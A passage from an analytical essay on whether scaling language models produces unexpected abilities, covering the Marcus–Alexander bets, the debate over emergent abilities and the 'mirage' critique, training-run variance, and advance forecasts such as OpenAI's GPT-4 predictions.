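His reason was that text contains very little of what people know about the world. In a later interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a child takes in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes by the age of four. That is fifty times as much as $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.

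Later models made the example less convincing. Five months after the interview, a version of GPT-3 worked out that if a dining table is too wide for a doorway, you can take its legs off. The lecture slides *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduce GPT-4's answer to a question about how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The answer starts by laying the book flat on a level surface as a base. A model that can work this out has very likely also learned that a table carries what is on it.

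LeCun was probably right that hardly anyone writes down the rule that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. But people constantly write about its consequences, such as coffee spilling when someone bumps a table, and a model has to learn something like the rule to predict those sentences well. His argument about the quantity of information is still persuasive for physical skill, because a robot can't learn from text how hard to push.

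In January 2020 Marcus had tested everyday reasoning with many more examples, giving GPT-2 the beginnings of short passages to continue. When a person put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For someone who grew up in Hamburg, it gave English as the person's fluent language. Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on the idea that a system can learn language from data alone, without built-in structure. He judged that the experiment had so far failed and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

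GPT-3 avoided many of these mistakes, so in August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of new ones. In one passage, a thirsty person with a cold pours a spoonful of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." It also proposed getting a dining table through a doorway by sawing the door in half.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander put the questions to a newer GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The newer model correctly continued five to seven of the nine passages that GPT-2 had gotten wrong, depending on how strictly the answers are graded. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on the passages that the original GPT-3 had failed. It still lost track of a conversation about whether to buy Jack a top, and concluded that he would "like a bottom". According to *GPT-4 solves Gary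 Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 later answered every question in Alexander's post correctly when given a short instruction.

Alexander described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but by 2022 OpenAI was also training its models on human demonstrations and ratings. Such training can matter more than size. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which, after such training, human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to much larger ones.

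Some of the original mistakes weren't really mistakes of reasoning, either. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", the newer GPT-3 added "Spanish", where Marcus wanted "English". Alexander pointed out that no American tells another American, in English, that he speaks fluent English. When he rewrote the passage to be about a person's first language, the model answered "English". A year earlier, nost had made the general point that a language model learns to continue a text as its author would, including the author's blunders, so a bad continuation doesn't prove that the model couldn't produce a good one.

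Alexander wrote that Marcus might still be right that language models lack something, but that none of his examples had identified what it was. He compared this to an imagined critic of ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, who complains that it greets the user again mid-conversation. A programmer could fix that, and the critic would still be right that ELIZA isn't intelligent.

### Alexander's bet on image generators

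The same post explains a bet Alexander had just made about AI image generation. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had recently come out and was bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected this problem to go away soon. A commenter, Vitor, thought the failure came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", and that truly fixing it would be about as hard as building full human-level AI.

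They agreed on five prompts:

1. a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a key-carrying raven perched on her shoulder
2. a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat, painted in oils
3. a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
4. an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms, rendered in 3D
5. a farmer who holds a red basketball inside a cathedral, as pixel art

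The best image generator as of June 1, 2025 would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if it got every detail right in at least one picture for three of the five.

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Scott Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the bet's five prompts, which involved a cat, a llama and a basketball. Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. After his readers objected, Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, had ten raters judge each picture. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell, and none of them thought that the robot looked like a farmer. In a blind comparison, they preferred DALL-E 2's pictures to Imagen's on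 two of the five prompts. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

| Date | System | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, revised to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

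Optimists had expected faster progress. In the public Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the crowd put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%. But Chen, the head of Surge AI, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 still couldn't put the key in the raven's mouth or the bell on the llama's tail. By the end of 2024 a win was close. Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, and a user who tried the prompts for *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four.

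GPT-4o settled the matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* shows all five scenes drawn correctly on the first try. Gwern Branwen, whom the two had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had clearly won. (Branwen was hardly neutral about scaling, but Marcus didn't dispute the result either.)

Alexander won on the terms of the bet, but he had also forecast that a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 failed to do so, and the system that succeeded, GPT-4o, works differently. DALL-E is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as a new approach, built into the same model that handles text. It is autoregressive, like a language model, so it produces a picture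 piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. OpenAI (2025) called the difference fundamental. The company hasn't explained the whole process, and the newsletter Interconnects published a guess that GPT-4o makes a rough version this way and a diffusion model then finishes it.

This isn't a case of scaling alone, but it doesn't fit the skeptics' account much better. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, Google's Parti had already shown similar abilities in 2022, at lower quality. Parti was also autoregressive, and it passed two prompts that September, when DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none. The method that succeeded was therefore at least three years old and had needed a better model. Some of Alexander's commenters had said that getting such prompts exactly right would take an entirely new paradigm beyond language models, but it seems to have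 taken a language model that generates the images itself.

### A forecast that larger models would disappoint

Most of the limits above concern a single weakness, but nost's essay was a forecast about language models in general. He had read tens of thousands of samples of their writing. He drafted the essay in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with notes where he had changed his mind. He agreed with the enthusiasts that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but he doubted that any affordable increase in scale would make models noticeably smarter.

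His evidence was better than most. He observed that on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that developers had fine-tuned for each task. He argued that the abilities looked new only because researchers had measured the small models differently, and concluded that scaling mostly "de-noises" what small models can already do. He predicted that larger models would be highly useful but banal, and not smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't.

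He was right that they would be useful. GPT-3 had written a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive, and he also forecast that GPT-4 would contradict itself less often but would still do it. That forecast has also proved correct, since newer models still contradict themselves, but less often.

He claimed that abilities grow gradually, almost never in jumps. Four months later, in November, he added that he had written this without knowing about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its organizers had shown preliminary results in which some tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. PaLM's result on WiC a few months later was another exception.

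Nost's forecast about abstract reasoning looks the worst. He thought models would stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. By 2025 Alexander could quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared working with an AI to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. But nost was predicting the effect of more scale, and developers had meanwhile begun to use RL to train models to reason at length. He had also described what was missing. He wrote in the comments that his own thinking is a game between a "babbler" that produces arguments and a critic that throws most of them out, whereas a language model can't take back what it has written. Models that have learned to check their work and start over do part of the critic's job. So he may have been right about pretraining by itself, but the remedy was closer to an ordinary refinement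 than to a new theory of thought.

The best objection to the essay came from a commenter who writes as janus, and it applies even if scaling does nothing except reduce errors. Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability $p$. It completes the task with probability $p^n$. For a task of 100 steps:

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003 \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

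On a task with many steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right almost never finishes, while one that gets 99.9% right usually does. A modest improvement in the accuracy of single steps would therefore look like a new ability to someone who watched finished tasks. In reply, nost said he hadn't thought of this argument. He added that ordinary writing also takes many steps yet improves smoothly, so the jump should occur only where the success rate passes through the right range.

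This weakens his distinction between fewer errors and new strengths, especially for long tasks. Answering a question about trophies takes a step or two, but breaking into a company's network and staying there takes many, so an agent might become able to do it just by making mistakes less often. Real agents can also notice some errors and try again, which the formula leaves out.

### Memorized answers, patches and new mistakes

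Marcus replied to Alexander's victory post a day later in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won but called the bet stupid. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. Developers can also hire people to produce extra examples for any known failure. Either way, success on those prompts wouldn't show a general ability.

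If models had only memorized the published items, they should do badly on new ones that are no harder. In 2022, Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 a similar question alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee topped by a red basketball, which wasn't one of the five prompts. Publicity didn't help DALL-E 3 much either, since it still failed three prompts after its makers had more than a year to notice the well-known bet. Contamination remains possible because outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's training data, but this evidence makes it unlikely that memorization explains all of the progress.

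Marcus then asked for a harder picture, of a stage with five characters in a fixed order: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child who carries a donkey, and a doctor who carries a bicycle that has no wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. In the first picture, the man had both arms and the bear had only two heads. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when Marcus asked it to find the errors.

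He took this as a sign that the model does well on prompts people have discussed and worse on others. But his new prompt was also harder, because it had many more details to keep straight and included things that pictures almost never show. Alexander's own experiment helps to separate these explanations. He asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. Most of those details came straight from the famous prompts, but GPT-4o still couldn't get the picture quite right, so familiarity wasn't enough when there were too many details. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and admitted that he couldn't prove it.

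The charge of patching amounts to a charge of memorization if human feedback fixes only the published question. If the feedback fixes the whole class of questions, scale isn't the cause of the improvement, but that doesn't help the skeptic much, because training on human feedback is the kind of ordinary refinement that won't be enough according to the ceiling claim.

The skeptics' remaining reply is that old mistakes come back in new forms, and on this point they have the better record. Marcus found half a dozen failures of compositionality in GPT-4o in under an hour. The main disagreement is over what such failures mean. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reconstructs Marcus's view as the argument that no one with a model of the world would make such ridiculous mistakes, so the system has no such model and someone will have to add one. Alexander answers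 that people have world models only as loosely as they have consistent preferences. If so, a system can have more or less of a world model, and a ridiculous mistake shows only that it doesn't have enough of one.

A single failure fits both views, but the failure rate on new items of the same difficulty should keep falling if Alexander is right and level off if an essential part is missing. Marcus thinks the limitations are built into language models, and he predicted in 2025 that people would still easily find clear counterexamples at the end of 2027, which is now a year away. OpenAI has since released better image generators, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports more accurate infographics and layout, a skill close to labeling parts, which was one of the weaknesses Marcus had pointed out.

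## The 2022 list of sudden abilities and the dispute over measurement

In 2022 Jason Wei, then a researcher at Google, and 15 colleagues listed dozens of abilities that large language models had and smaller ones lacked, including the one PaLM showed on the word-sense test. They called such abilities emergent and inferred that nobody could predict them by extending the trend from smaller models.

An emergent ability is supposed to appear suddenly and to surprise people. Critics soon argued that the suddenness was an illusion created by how the abilities were measured. How much this weakens the scaling objection depends on whether the objection relies on suddenness or surprise.

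### How the survey found its examples

Wei and colleagues took published test scores for several families of models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The models in a family share a basic design and differ mainly in scale. They plotted each model's accuracy on the vertical axis against its training computation on the horizontal axis, where equal steps multiply the computation by equal amounts. They counted an ability as emergent if accuracy stayed near the level expected from guessing up to some scale and then rose well above that level.

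Three of the tests illustrate the team's findings. One covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, and its makers chose the questions to trip up GPT-3. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from history to law, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Family | Parameters of last model near chance | Parameters of first model well above | Increase in computation |
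|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2-fold |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion | 5-fold |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| MMLU average | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |

The last column shows that "sudden" applies only loosely to most of these abilities. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so Gopher's TruthfulQA score could have risen gradually between those sizes. Only GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply within a doubling of computation.

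The thresholds also vary between model families. LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 before it could do the arithmetic. On 14 other tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had more parameters and used more computation, did not. Something besides scale must have helped PaLM, and Wei and colleagues mention that better training data can lower a threshold. Therefore, only comparisons within a family are evidence about scaling alone.

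Most of the examples came from BIG-Bench, the collection of tests that nost had not known about. Two members of the team sorted its 210 tasks by hand. Scores improved steadily with scale on 58 tasks and stayed near chance before rising sharply on 67. No model could yet do another 45. The remaining 40 fit no category, often because a task had too few questions or because scores were unrelated to model size.

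The team found no clear pattern in the 67 tasks. Tasks about analogies, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotions were the most likely to improve suddenly. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks did, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest examples had been arithmetic problems. Knowing a task's subject would therefore not have helped much to predict how scores on it would grow.

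Wei and colleagues also called the 45 unsolved tasks "prime candidates for future emergence". These included sudoku, mathematical induction and a Python programming challenge. This was a loose forecast that named no dates or model sizes, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Models have since become very good at programming, though reinforcement learning helped. Wei and colleagues also said that some abilities might never appear, or might stop improving before they became useful.

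Later that year, Wei extended the count in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The total consists of 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 results from separate papers and 12 prompting or training techniques that help only large models. It is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the MMLU subjects all belong to one exam with one format, and 44 of them rose above chance in the same model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. A model that couldn't handle multiple-choice questions would fail every subject, however much astronomy or accounting it had learned.

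### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

In the best-known critique, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced the jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a correct answer is $L$ tokens long ($L$ is a length here, not the loss), that a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and that mistakes on different tokens are independent. If the model gets credit only for a perfect answer, then

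$$\text{accuracy} = p^{L}$$

The probability $p$ is tied to the loss. The penalty for a token is $-\log p$, so $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for illustration that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, as scaling laws suggest, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \text{accuracy}(N) = \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

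These formulas contain no sudden jumps. Suppose a researcher tests six models, each larger than the last by the same factor, and each increase in size halves the loss per token on some task.

| Model | Loss per token | Single token right | 5-token answer right | 20-token answer right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 0.00001% | 11.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
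| C | 0.2 | 82% | 36.8% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 90% | 60.7% | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| E | 0.05 | 95% | 77.9% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| F | 0.025 | 98% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

On the 5-token task, progress is visible from the start. On a 20-token task with 100 questions, models A and B would almost certainly score zero, C would get one or two right, and E would get more than a third. A researcher who had tested only A, B and E would report a sudden ability, even though the number of wrong tokens fell from each model to the next, by nearly half each time toward the end.

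In arguing against nost's essay, janus used the same formula to show how making fewer small errors could add up to a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues instead took it as a reason to doubt that the model had changed in any fundamental way.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also attributes the apparent jumps to small tests and too few large models. A test with 100 questions can't measure an accuracy of 0.03%, so a model with such a weak ability will usually score zero.

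Multiple-choice tests distort progress differently. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% gets no credit, but raising the right option to 32% gets it full credit. The Brier score avoids this because small improvements in the probabilities change the score. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability the model gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

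Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. In the first, they had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact scoring, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the same answers showed gradual improvement. When they used many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact scoring. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula implies. The test's weakness is that it used only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the smooth curve has no data points in that range.

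For BIG-Bench, they used published results and Wei's annotations. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. When they took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice scoring and switched to the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a widely used metric will appear often among both jumps and steady curves. The LaMDA comparison doesn't have this problem, because only the scoring changed.

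In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues used their choice of metric to produce sudden abilities in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress pictures and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear abruptly. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly. These results prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in Wei's list.

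They also warned that a few jumps would probably appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations. They claimed only that the reported emergent abilities might well be artifacts, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

### What the smooth curves left out

Wei and colleagues had already found evidence for part of the critique. They plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks, and in all six the loss fell as small models grew, even though their accuracy stayed near chance. They concluded that small models make progress that accuracy does not show.

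Their charts also contain some evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. On three tasks with written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. The change in loss was sharpest on a task in which the model converts words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling. Scores that give partial credit also jumped, but this is weaker evidence than the change in loss, because such scores can also change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues found in a simulation that one of them, ROUGE-L-Sum, drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%.

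The three multiple-choice tasks show that a smooth curve can mislead. As models grew, the loss on the right option fell steadily, starting long before they could tell right answers from wrong ones. But the loss on the wrong options also fell, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities of any kind, which lowered the average loss for every option. The losses on right and wrong options began to separate only at a certain scale, and that was when accuracy rose.

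A year after the survey, Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that if a user asks for 15 + 23, only 38 is useful. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary. Some critics had blamed the logarithmic horizontal axis, so he redrew the arithmetic chart with a linear one, and GPT-3's jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Most importantly, he wrote that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when models would start getting exact answers right, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

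In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared emergence to learning to jump over a hurdle. The height an athlete can clear increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short time. A coach who measures how high she can jump can predict when she will clear it. Barak thought many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, don't allow such predictions because success requires getting many steps right together. Nobody may know what those steps are until some system has done the task, so even a precise forecast of the loss may not show which new tasks a model could do with ten times the computation.

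Gwern Branwen objected that the smooth metrics were chosen in hindsight. The BIG-Bench test writers chose accuracy before they knew how scores would change with scale. Counting token edits came later, to explain jumps that researchers had already seen. More than two years after the critique, he asked what these metrics had successfully predicted.

He was a bit hard on partial credit, an idea obvious enough that researchers could have tried it beforehand. But he was right about what the critique had tested. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted how existing models would look under another metric, but they did not forecast what a larger model that had not yet been trained would be able to do. Some researchers have since tried to make such forecasts. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), for example, describes a method for predicting an ability up to a fourfold increase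 in computation before it appears.

So the critique explains much of the suddenness in the 2022 list, and probably most of it for tasks where the answer must match exactly. It explains less of the surprise, because nobody had used a smooth curve to predict that GPT-3 would add three-digit numbers.

### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same design, data and model size can produce models with different abilities, because training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order. Companies rarely see this variation because they can't afford to train their largest models twice. Both sides of the dispute had usually treated an ability as something that a model of a given size either has or lacks, which leaves out this variation.

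Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied models small enough to train hundreds of times. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies at each model size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

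This can make gradual change look sudden. As the networks grew, the share of copies that succeeded and the average accuracy of those copies both rose gradually. But someone who trained only one copy at each size would see a jump whenever one copy failed and the next, slightly larger one succeeded. On a similar counting task, the researchers found one random seed that gave an almost straight line and another that gave a textbook case of emergence.

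When Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a metric that changes continuously, the copies still formed two groups. This is evidence against the strongest form of the mirage argument. Some copies could also do the longer sums as soon as the network had three layers, well before most copies could, which counts against the idea that an ability needs the size at which people first notice it.

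The researchers then used Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models. They replaced part of the top of each network with random values and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When a tenth of the training data was MMLU questions, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. In one group, the model scored near zero because it never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. In the other, it scored 25% or more. The model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run. The loss on general text showed no such split.

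These are small models, and the Qwen experiment was mostly about learning an answer format, so it isn't clear how much the result applies to the largest systems. If it does apply, a company that trains one flagship model will get one of a range of possible outcomes. Even the best forecast could only give probabilities, so the company could still be surprised.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík gives a reason to expect such differences in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He cites an experiment in which changing a single parameter by about $10^{-10}$ at the start of training had as much effect as choosing new starting values for all of them. He compares neural networks to the weather, which follows fixed laws but magnifies tiny differences.

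Other researchers have looked for sudden change within a single training run. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare letter by letter. Early in training, its output changed abruptly from fragments to real words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. One tiny model is weak evidence about large ones, and time in training is not the same as scale.

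### Were the surprises narrow?

A skeptic can grant that the abilities were unexpected but argue that they were too narrow to matter. The best support for this argument is Wei's list, which includes matching Swahili proverbs with English ones, guessing a film from a row of emoji and putting words in alphabetical order. These are short exercises that a computer can grade, and none requires a model to pursue a goal for days or recover from setbacks in the world.

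The failures support the skeptic even more. Wei and colleagues found that the categories with a large share of BIG-Bench tasks that no model could do included computer code, tasks with many steps, long inputs and repeated interaction, all of which an agent needs to handle. In 2022, then, scaling was producing surprises mainly in abilities that had little to do with agency. Models have since improved greatly at code and long tasks, but developers had also begun to train them with RL, so scaling alone doesn't explain the improvement.

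However, it would be strange to call a model narrow because each of the many skills it was tested on is narrow. The largest PaLM model scored above chance on 25 BIG-Bench tasks that every earlier model had failed, without being trained specifically for any of them. The tasks ranged from causal judgment to detecting sarcasm. Chinchilla's 44 exam subjects included virology and computer security, though passing a multiple-choice exam in computer security is much easier than breaking into a bank.

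The list also includes only abilities that people thought to test. Wei pointed out that no one has tried every possible task, so models may have abilities that nobody has looked for.

Sheng Lu and colleagues offered a more ambitious version of the narrowness reply in 2024. They attributed the apparent abilities to in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. Larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt, and developers train them to follow written instructions, so they do better on many tests without having gained a separate ability for each. If these factors fully explain the results, they argued, a model is unlikely to have a hidden dangerous ability that its developers never taught it.

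The explanation may well be correct for many of the tests, but the strength of GPT-3's in-context learning was itself unexpected. Tracing dozens of small surprises to one general ability leaves a single surprise that is broader than any of them. The explanation also doesn't cover every result, since GPT-3 could do most two-digit additions with no examples in its prompt and no training on instructions, and memorized sums probably can't account for that.

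The conclusion about safety is the weakest part of the argument. A finding about models from 2024 and earlier sets no limit on later models, which are larger and have had much more RL. Memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning are also not obviously harmless. A model would need only these to recall thousands of published software flaws, read the code of an unfamiliar program in its prompt and work out which flaw applies. That would put the program at risk whether or not the ability was truly emergent.

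### Emergence in the physicist's sense

Some scientists think the dispute misuses the word "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, start from its meaning in the study of complex systems. A glass of water contains an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer can use a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, to predict how the water will flow. The flow is emergent because a new, much shorter description works at that level without the details of the molecules, whether or not the flow is surprising or begins suddenly.

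By this standard, a jump in test scores proves little. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds its last missing piece, and no one would call its sudden success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network that it has formed compact concepts and uses them. Their best candidates include a transformer that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example, which had nothing to do with scale, because another study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

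They distinguished emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable, but no one thinks a mathematician is a large collection of calculators. They defined intelligence as solving many problems with a few ideas that carry over from one to another, and they saw no proof of it in language models. They also wrote that several abilities once described as emergent had later proved fragile, and that nobody had conclusively verified that any of them were new, general and unpredictable. They wrote this in 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026.

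Havlík disagrees. He thinks neural networks are emergent in the same way as natural systems, because their abilities arise from many simple parts working together and no one can derive those abilities from the behavior of single neurons. In his view, people arguing over metrics miss this.

Their disagreement about the word has little effect on the scaling objection. A system could be dangerous with a vast collection of separate tricks or with a few elegant concepts, although the concepts would probably serve it better in unfamiliar situations. More importantly, Krakauer and colleagues concede near the end that science has no theory for predicting which tasks larger models will manage and which require a change in the network's internal structure. A skeptic would need such a theory to be sure of the ceiling claim's second premise, that one capacity is out of reach at any affordable scale.

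### Surprise without suddenness

The scaling objection depends on abilities having been unexpected, whether or not they were sudden. Its premise is that people have misjudged the limits of current methods. An ability that grew steadily when everyone expected it to level off supports that premise as well as an abrupt one does. GPT-3's score on the rotated-word puzzle, for example, rose gently through all eight models, and no one had published a forecast that it would. A sudden ability that people had correctly predicted would not support the premise.

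Suddenness matters more for safety in practice. If a dangerous ability grows slowly, developers have time to notice it in a weaker model, provided that they measure the right thing, but they may get no warning if it appears between two consecutive models. Schaeffer's critique is encouraging because it suggests that the right measure could reveal gradual growth, if someone can find that measure early enough.

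It may also weaken the objection somewhat. The skeptic in the earlier example was 90% sure of the ceiling claim, and her confidence fell to 75% after a surprise that was four times as likely if she was a bad judge. If she learns that a simple chart of partial credit would have shown the ability coming, she might decide that the experts had just measured poorly, and count the surprise as only twice as likely. Her confidence would then fall only to 83%. This discount is reasonable if experts have changed how they measure. If they still judge limits by whether a model completes the whole task, their next statement about a limit deserves no more trust than the last one.

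The critique also implies that a score of zero on a task, the starting point of many arguments for a ceiling, is poor evidence of one by itself. Skeptics seldom mention this. The smallest GPT-3 models seemed to score zero at arithmetic until Schaeffer and colleagues asked enough questions to detect that they were above chance. On all six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss was improving while accuracy stayed flat. It would be better evidence of a ceiling if a sensitive measure of progress toward the task stayed flat as models were scaled up.

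## Attempts to predict abilities before they appear

Forecasting an ability before a model has it is a fairer test of predictability than looking for a trend afterward. Once a larger model exists, it is easy to draw a curve through its score and those of smaller models and conclude that the result was predictable. Since 2022, forecasters have used their judgment, sometimes for money, to predict abilities in advance, and researchers have tried to do so by measuring small models.

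Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models have a predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. The paper appeared a few months before Wei's survey. They compared the problem to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than a particular day. Their examples of sudden gains included GPT-3's addition and Google models that write short programs. When the number of parameters in the Google models doubled from 68 to 138 billion, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in parameters.

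They also pointed out that being able to predict a larger model's loss makes investing in it less risky, so companies have good reason to build it before they know what it will be able to do.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that OpenAI registered before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI had already predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the computation. It then used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the computation to try to predict GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python functions.

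The forecast relied on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a set of problems $P$ and found that it followed an approximate power law in the training computation $C$, with positive constants $\alpha$ and $k$:

$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Logarithms make weak abilities measurable. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts contributes 6.9 to the average, and one that solves it once in ten contributes 2.3. With a single attempt per problem, both would usually fail.

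OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI's advance prediction is much better evidence than a curve drawn afterward, but it is only part of what a skeptic needs. The method requires every small model to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts, so OpenAI predicted the growth of an ability its small models already had. It left out the problems those models were least likely to be able to solve. OpenAI's report also gives no advance forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth.

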